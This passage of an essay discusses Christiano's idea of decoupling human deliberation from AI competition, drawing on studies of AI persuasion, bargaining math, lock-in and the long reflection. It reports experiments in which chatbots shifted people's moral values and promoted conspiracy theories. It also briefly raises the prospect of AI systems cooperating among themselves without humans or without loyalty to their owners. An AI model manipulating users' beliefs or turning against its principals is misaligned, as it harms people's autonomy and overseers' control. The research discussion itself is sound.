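Researchers have also begun the work that Dai said nobody was doing, of telling manipulation apart from honest influence. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) uses deliberative polls as its standard. In such a poll, a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, questions experts and talks in small groups, and organisers survey their opinions before and after. In the study, 4,088 Americans discussed 65 proposals from these polls with AI models that had not been told to persuade them, and their opinions tended to shift in the same directions as in the polls. But talking to an AI did not bring Democrats and Republicans closer together, as the polls had. An AI can apparently give people much of the information they would get from a good discussion without helping them settle their differences. Hewitt and colleagues also point out that people can arrive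 at similar opinions in very different ways, so a match with the polls doesn't rule out manipulation.

### Opinions and values

Christiano was worried about what people ultimately want, and moral values are closer to that than views on housing policy are. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), participants rated the immorality of various acts, such as a manager promoting a relative who does her job badly, on a nine-point scale. A chatbot then tried to make them more lenient about the acts they had condemned and stricter about those they had excused. The average rating of the condemned acts fell from 7.5 to 7.0 straight afterwards and was 6.8 two weeks later.

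But only 53 people took part, most of them young, and 47 came back for the second test. The chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale, and extreme ratings tend to drift there when people answer a second time, though Teng and colleagues report that further checks ruled out this explanation. The chatbot had no consistent effect on how severely people wanted to punish the wrongdoer. Participants could also have changed their minds about one manager without changing their views of fairness.

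Most of these experiments measure the effects of one or two short conversations. *Talk2AI* (2026) followed people who discussed the same subject with an AI over four weeks, but even that is short compared with the years over which people form their values. Nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations add up or wear off as people get used to them. The experiments also can't show whether simple ideologies spread more easily than subtle ones, since they compare arguments for and against a single claim. They do make the commenter's fear more credible, because people who can't recognise a false claim have good reason to distrust a clever stranger.

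### Bargaining before and after the result

Even if Alice and Bob never deceive each other, competition can affect what they agree on. Part of deliberation is compromise, and the terms of a compromise depend on who has power. Christiano imagined Alice and Bob starting to talk while neither knows who will end up more influential. They talk at a comfortable pace while competition continues as fast as possible, so it may become clear that one of them has won before they reach an agreement.

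Suppose Alice and a rival each have an even chance of winning control of the whole world, and each values a share of it at the share's square root, so the first half is worth more than the second. An even split is worth √0.5, or about 0.71, to each of them. If they fight, each has a half chance of 1 and a half chance of 0, which is worth 0.5 on average. Both therefore prefer to split beforehand. Once Alice has won, though, she has the whole world, which is worth 1 to her, and sharing it equally would reduce that to 0.71. If she is selfish, she has no reason to share.

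The opportunity shrinks gradually as the result becomes clearer. If Alice's chance of winning is p, fighting is worth p to her, so she will accept any share above p². Bob will accept any share above (1 − p)².

| Alice's chance of winning | Least she will accept | Least Bob will accept | Left to bargain over |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 25% | 25% | 50% |
| 70% | 49% | 9% | 42% |
| 90% | 81% | 1% | 18% |
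| 99% | 98% | 0.01% | 2% |

Alice stops accepting an even split when her chance of winning passes about 71 per cent, but until the result is certain there is always some split that both prefer to fighting. This assumes that each extra bit of the world matters less to them than the last. Someone who wants to fill as much of the universe as possible with copies of something may value the second half as much as the first. Whatever the odds, two such people would gain nothing from agreeing to a split except what they would save by not fighting.

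Alice and Bob could try to reach a full agreement quickly, but Christiano thought this would be hard and that rushing might lead them far from the kind of deliberation they wanted. He suggested that they first make a very small agreement. They might promise to isolate themselves so that neither learns who won the contest until they have agreed on something better. Or they might wait until long after the contest to decide the division, and base it on a detailed prediction of what they would have agreed to if they had never learned who won.

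Isolation fits badly with the rest of his scheme, which relies on Alice to check that she still controls what her AI systems have gained for her. She can't check this without learning roughly how much they have gained. The second agreement avoids that problem, but the winner has to honour it after learning that she must give up half the world, so both would need AI systems that will enforce it against their owners.

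Christiano's other idea is that after Alice has won, and technology has advanced a good deal further, she could simulate what Bob would have done if he had won. Christiano thought that if she does this carefully enough, she won't know whether she is the real winner or a simulation that a victorious Bob is running to decide how generous to be to her. Alice and the simulated Bob can then negotiate without knowing who really won, as they could have done before the contest.

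In the square-root example, suppose Alice thinks the two possibilities are equally likely and expects Bob to treat her as she treats him. If she gives away a share x, she keeps 1 − x if she is real and gets x if she is simulated. Her expected value is 0.5√(1 − x) + 0.5√x, which is highest at an even split, where it is again 0.71. But the real Alice has to decide to run the simulation, and she won't if she is selfish and confident that she won. The idea seems most useful to a winner who already wants to be fair but doesn't know what fairness requires.

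Christiano admitted that he had no real story about how to cope with unequal power, though it worried him less than persuasion did.

### Spacecraft and slow talk

How long Alice and Bob can stay ignorant depends on how fast everything else is changing. The commenter who worried about ships too far apart to confer suggested several solutions. People could pause to settle their differences before launching. Otherwise, each ship could carry what it needed to decide for itself, such as a copy of its owner's mind or models of everyone the owner would have wanted to consult. Or the ships could launch first and then wait for instructions from Earth, signed with a secret code.

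Christiano was fairly optimistic about all of these. He thought minds running on advanced computers might be about a million times faster than biological ones, so there would be a vast amount of time to think before anyone left the solar system. Someone could also buy a small stake in every ship and put a trusted delegate on board. If all else failed, he thought the signed instructions would probably work. Their main weakness was that anyone who corrupted the people at home would also gain control of the ships, which is the same danger that Paul's AI faces, but on a much larger scale.

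The commenter replied that biological humans would still be slow. At the speeds Christiano describes, machines would do a century of thinking during an hour of ordinary conversation. This objection led him to concede that ten or more years of human deliberation might be unrealistic. Machines would then have to make agreements early to protect slower people. These are also the agreements that Alice and Bob most need before they know who has won.

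Christiano doubted that anyone could understand space travel well enough in advance to divide up the universe directly. He thought it more plausible that people would agree on a process for deciding and defer to it. He was more concerned that destructive technologies might force people to coordinate long before any ship left.

### Who gains and who loses

Christiano expected decoupling to be politically contentious, because any way of doing it will help some people at others' expense. Those who are ahead in AI or weapons will prefer decoupling to a pause that would erase their lead, and their rivals may prefer the pause. People who favour decoupling may also disagree about how to do it. Some people have goals that competition already serves. For example, anyone who only wants something from Earth to spread across the universe has little to gain from letting people deliberate first.

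Limits on persuasion also put some people at a disadvantage. Restricting advertising weakens people with money to spend on it, and stopping people from shouting one another down weakens those whose views are most persuasive when shouted. Christiano expected such people to use their advantages to prevent decoupling while they still could.

AI adds to this list the companies that build the most persuasive models. Hackenburg and colleagues note that even if everyone had equal access to such models, these companies could still bias public debate by deciding which positions the models will defend. A rule against AI persuasion would reduce the companies' influence, but also that of small charities and campaign groups, which could otherwise use cheap AI to argue on more equal terms with richer opponents.

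## Whether people reflect well without competitive pressure

Christiano was uneasy about what people in Alice's position would do with their time, even if nobody manipulated them and their AI systems could match every rival. In an ideal form of decoupling, the resources people end up with don't depend at all on how they deliberate. People who think badly could therefore go on doing so forever, and could put enormous wealth into projects that nobody really likes. He thought competition was an important check on people's sanity and found it scary to remove, though on balance he was excited about decoupling.

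Christiano gave three examples. Alice, who is less thoughtful here than earlier in the essay, decides that she doesn't care what happens to her resources and never wants to think about it. Bob's community has such bad habits of reasoning that it keeps getting facts wrong and reaches insane conclusions about how to use its wealth. Charlie is careless, and given enough time he is bound to build a misaligned AI or drive himself mad. Today all three would gradually lose out to people who care more about influence, are better informed or are more careful.

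Competition corrects some of these faults better than others. If Bob's community is wrong about engineering, its bridges will fall down and it will fall behind its rivals, but it may flourish even if it is wrong about what is worth doing. Competition can also penalize people who aren't obviously mistaken, such as Alice, who loses because she doesn't want power.

Christiano didn't think competition was a reliable safeguard, let alone the best one. A careful person could get much of the benefit by looking for choices that would make her lose a competition and asking whether she stood by them. But he feared that most people are not careful enough, and that it might be worth forcing them to keep themselves honest. People could agree on safe kinds of competition, such as states competing to be good places to live. They could also accept temporary restrictions, to be relaxed once they had shown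 reasonably high competence. He had no settled view on any of these ideas.

Competition between good places to live would help anyone who wanted to leave Bob's community. It would do little to reduce the community's wealth unless people could take their share with them, and those who agree with the community won't want to leave. Restrictions would stop Charlie, but someone has to decide what counts as competence, and Bob's community will have its own view of what should count.

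### The exchange with Wei Dai

In the comments, Dai asked whether people had ever deliberated well except under competitive pressure. He said today's standards of reasoning came from the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid being conquered or to compete in living standards. He thought that without such pressure, societies can quickly slide back or drift at random, and that nobody knows how to prevent this.

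Christiano saw how well people reflect without competitive pressure as a question of degree. On the optimistic view, a few people go wrong and competition eliminates them. On the pessimistic view, almost everyone goes wrong and only competition makes progress possible. At the extreme, everyone goes wrong, and humanity has to keep splitting into groups so that the better ones can win.

Christiano didn't see much evidence that permanent decline would be widespread. Many scenarios of decline depend on insecure property and threats of violence, but the decoupled world he had in mind would have secure property and a good life for everyone. As a possible counterexample, he considered that communist China may have changed course only because it had failed to solve basic practical problems, and would have stayed on the same course if life had been comfortable. But he saw little evidence for that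 either.

Dai admitted that he had no direct evidence of permanent decline, which would be hard to get without seeing the far future. He pointed instead to decline around him. In local policy debates, people had begun to weigh arguments by the speaker's race and sex. On the other side of politics, several people close to him were sure that Donald Trump had won the 2020 election, and he could not change their minds. One of them, whom he had once thought sane enough to trust with a great deal of his money, feared for Dai's life because Dai planned to get a COVID vaccine. But all this happened in a competitive society, and competition for votes and attention may well have made it worse.

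Dai then suggested two ways in which standards of reasoning could drift. People choose beliefs partly for what they signal to others, so beliefs about how to reason may change at random, as fashions in clothing do. In the past, some groups may have developed good habits by luck and spread them by outcompeting other groups. Without competition, it is unclear what would correct bad habits. New technology can also unintentionally disrupt old habits, and Dai thought cable news and social media had done so. Christiano's slow communities would keep new technology out of their deliberation until they were ready for it. Dai wasn't sure how many people would choose to live that way, and thought that the damage done beforehand might never be repaired.

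In a separate comment, Dai argued that people think and talk largely to show that they are clever, loyal or rich, because this wins them allies, mates and better careers. He asked what would happen to this motive, and to the quality of discussion, once AI assistants had taken over the competition. Christiano does not appear to have answered.

The question matters because status may be the hardest thing for people to delegate. An AI can earn money for Alice, but it can't easily be admired on her behalf. If people keep choosing beliefs to impress one another after the rivalry that punishes false beliefs has ended, the part of competition that Dai blamed for drift will continue without the part he credited with correcting it.

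### What the estimates imply

Dai thought people would easily lose more than 50 per cent of the future's potential value by failing to deliberate correctly. Christiano guessed they would lose 10 per cent through "easy" failures, which the wisest people now alive could avoid, and another 10 per cent through "hard" ones. He thought competitive discipline might halve the losses from easy failures but would not help with most of the hard ones.

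On Christiano's numbers, competitive discipline reduces the total loss by about 0.5 × 10 = 5 percentage points, from 20 per cent to 15. Giving it up is worthwhile if competition would do more than 5 points of damage. Dai didn't say how much competition could reduce his 50 per cent figure. If it could halve that figure, discipline would be worth 25 points, and giving it up would be much harder to justify. The dispute therefore depends on how common lasting error is.

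Dai raised this too, replying that Christiano must be pretty sure almost everyone would eventually snap out of bad ideas, and asking whether he was relying on observation, history or some mechanism. Christiano doesn't seem to have answered this either. His figures are also ambiguous. A 20 per cent loss might mean that one person in five stays wrong for ever, or that there is a one in five chance that everybody does. In the first case the other four could still argue or bargain with the fifth, but in the second nobody would be left to notice the mistake.

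Christiano was the more optimistic of the two, but he still thought the value lost to bad deliberation was about as important as AI alignment. He guessed that the problem received between a tenth and a hundredth as much investment as alignment.

### Making a mistake permanent

Christiano thought lock-in would be the main cause of the easy failures, more than ordinary bad thinking. Someone who is wrong can change her mind later, unless she has told her AI systems to make sure her present view prevails. He called lock-in one of his largest concerns about AI after alignment. He thought totalitarianism, which people often discuss in connection with lock-in, was a small minority of the risk. He wasn't sure whether a totalitarian society would be more prone to lock-in than a global democracy.

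*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) argued that artificial general intelligence would make it possible to preserve detailed values perfectly, and to build institutions that could pursue them for at least millions of years, and plausibly trillions. The philosopher William MacAskill explained how a government could do this in *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The government could train an AI to enforce a constitution, put it in charge of robot soldiers and police, and store copies of it in several places. As the enforcing systems learned and changed, the government could reload the original to check them. MacAskill compared this to calling up the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the American constitution.

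Individuals could lock in their views too. MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to alter their own beliefs and preferences precisely. A religious zealot might choose a certainty that no evidence could shake, and others might face social pressure to make themselves permanently unable to tolerate some hated opinion. If Dai is right that people follow fashion in their beliefs, a belief that would otherwise have passed out of fashion could become permanent.

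Temporary lock-in can become permanent. Leaders who can secure their power for 10 years may use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". He expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in how good the future might be, mostly through events other than extinction or AI takeover.

He also lists competition among the forces that have kept societies changing. Competition might end if one power dominated the world, or if defence became so much easier than attack that nobody could conquer anyone. The second condition is close to what decoupling requires, because Alice can take her time only if her holdings are safe. But the same safety would protect Bob's community from correction. Competition also gives people a reason to lock in their values. MacAskill points out that leaving the future open can look reckless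 if fascists might take over later, so people who felt secure would have less to fear from leaving it open.

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib are more sceptical about lock-in. In *Liberalism Forever* (2026), they note that the 2022 argument assumes a single institution with uncontested military and economic dominance, which has never existed and which elections, separated powers and individual rights are meant to prevent. They also doubt that people who disagree would choose an unbreakable deal enforced by AI when they could have contracts and laws of whatever strength they liked. This is a good reply to fears of a world dictatorship, but it is weaker against Christiano's fear, because people can each fix their own beliefs in private without a dominant institution.

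### Limits on binding commitments

Christiano was most inclined to deal with lock-in by restricting some kinds of binding commitment that AI would make possible. He called these restrictions "paternalistic" and didn't say which commitments he meant.

A complete ban would have a large downside because it would rule out the early deals that Alice and Bob needed to make before either knew who would win. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) shows how much two evenly matched great powers could lose without such a deal. Suppose the winner will control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each power's satisfaction rises with the logarithm of what it holds, the gamble is worth only as much to each as a guaranteed 100 units (√(10,000 × 1)), whereas an even split would give each 5,000.

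On the other hand, people may sign away things whose value they don't yet understand. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most people were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost at once for trivial sums. A small group of insiders ended up with the wealth. If AI has made human labour worth little, people who make this mistake can't earn the money back.

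Forethought suggests several safeguards. People might have to pass a test of understanding before making a deal. A court, or a later AI model that both sides had agreed on, could cancel deals that were foolish given what people could have known at the time. Society could also cap the share of future resources that anyone may commit, perhaps at 10 per cent. Deals could expire or come up for review, as the 1959 Antarctic Treaty did after 30 years. Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes MacAskill's essay, lists explicitly temporary commitments among its ways of keeping options open. But as an expiry date approaches, each side has a reason to race for a stronger bargaining position, which brings competition back.

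The cap seems the best fit for Christiano's problem, because nobody has to judge who is wise. Bob's community could commit a tenth of its future to an insane project and would still have the rest if it later recognized the mistake. But a cap on deals wouldn't stop its members from altering their own minds, which requires no deal.

### A reflection that never ends

The economist Robin Hanson attacked the long reflection in *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (2021). He argued that irreversible change is ordinary, because many small choices add up within a few decades to deep social changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing such change for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics, and Hanson thought this would amount to "world government". He also expected people to get used to a static world of discussion,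 and many to come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, any small group could veto the attempt, and the reflection might go on forever.

Toby Ord, one of the philosophers who proposed the long reflection, answered Hanson in the comments on *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), a later essay by Dai. He said Hanson was attacking a straw man, because neither he nor MacAskill had proposed banning all new technology until the reflection was over. They wanted to delay radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy. Someone would still have to stop everyone else from taking those steps, perhaps for thousands of years, so Hanson's problem is smaller but remains. A commenter in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, an online discussion from 2021, thought the real disagreement was about values, since Hanson doesn't aim at a future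 that is good by present standards. That may explain why Hanson dislikes the idea, but his argument about vetoes doesn't depend on his values.

Hanson's criticism applies more to pausing than to decoupling, because nobody has to stop the whole world from changing if AI systems go on competing. Goldstein and Salib make a similar objection about economic growth. At 3 per cent a year, the economy would be more than 360 times larger after 200 years, so a 200-year reflection meant to prepare for such changes would first have to block even modest growth. Decoupling lets that growth continue. But Hanson's worry about people who never finish reflecting still applies, because Alice's AI systems would support her however long she took.

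Another of Goldstein and Salib's arguments is more of a problem for decoupling. People may avoid moral arguments that threaten what they already want, but avoiding them has a downside. A visionary who retreats to the desert to keep his ideas pure may die there, while an evangelist who stays to win converts risks being converted himself. Under decoupling, AI systems would feed and guard the visionary for as long as he liked. Goldstein and Salib accept that their argument requires open discussion to favour true ideas over merely catchy ones. The experiment in which an AI promoted conspiracy theories about as effectively as it debunked them gives some reason to doubt that it does.

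They also defend elections as a way to correct errors. Voters don't need to know which policy is best as long as they can tell that things are going badly and remove the government. This looks like a good candidate for Christiano's safe competition. But if AI systems keep everyone comfortable, people may not notice that things are going badly, a possibility he raised about China.

### Where good values come from

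By 2026 Dai had come to believe that people's problems went well beyond a lack of time to think. In *The Long (Self-)Correction* he wrote that people are bad at philosophy, don't realise how bad they are, are easy to manipulate and care a great deal about status. He thought fixing this would take a long time and might not work. His main hope was that humans, having "seemingly, mysteriously, made progress" in the past, might continue to do so if they preserved the conditions for it and gave nobody the power to derail it permanently. But if nobody knows what caused the progress, it is hard to know whether decoupling would preserve those conditions.

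One commenter thought moral progress came from large numbers of people with different blind spots correcting one another, which could continue under decoupling if they kept talking. Another pointed out that machines had made it easier to treat others decently, since a rich person today has much less use for slaves than a noble did in 1526. If so, a comfortable and secure life might improve people's values, as Christiano hoped.

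The AI researcher Beren Millidge gave competition more credit in a December 2025 talk in San Diego. He argued that slack, meaning freedom from pressure to do whatever works best, mostly makes people drift towards strange things they don't value. Competition rewards cooperation, he argued, because a group that works together can beat individuals who fight alone. In his view, kindness and friendship evolved to hold groups together, anger and envy evolved to make people punish cheats, and cultures later turned such drives into ideas like justice and duty. He thought competing AI systems might develop something similar.

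He said this requires the competitors to have roughly equal power, so that a coalition can restrain any one of them. They must also gain from working together, remember how others have behaved and communicate well. And they mustn't be too clever, because values like "do not steal" are rules of thumb for agents that can't calculate exactly when stealing would benefit them. AI systems that could calculate this might cooperate most of the time without any values that people would recognise.

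One commenter objected that friendship for its own sake is very different from cooperation that lasts only while it is useful. Another said that corporations have reputations and keep agreements, yet a world containing only corporations would be dead. A third argued that no natural force, including slack and competition, reliably produces goodness. In what appears to be his reply, Millidge mostly agreed. He said that competition can produce goodness, and did so in human evolution, but that cooperation among AI systems need not include humans.

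Equal power is the hardest condition for humans to meet. A commenter noted that evolution produced goodness among humans of similar power, and that our treatment of other creatures was not encouraging. Once people left the competition to their AI systems, the pressure that might favour kindness would act on those systems instead of on people, who would depend on the systems staying loyal.

Millidge suggested connecting human brains directly to computers so that people could take part in AI society. That might make people worth cooperating with again, but it would also expose them to the pressure to change quickly that decoupling was meant to protect them from.
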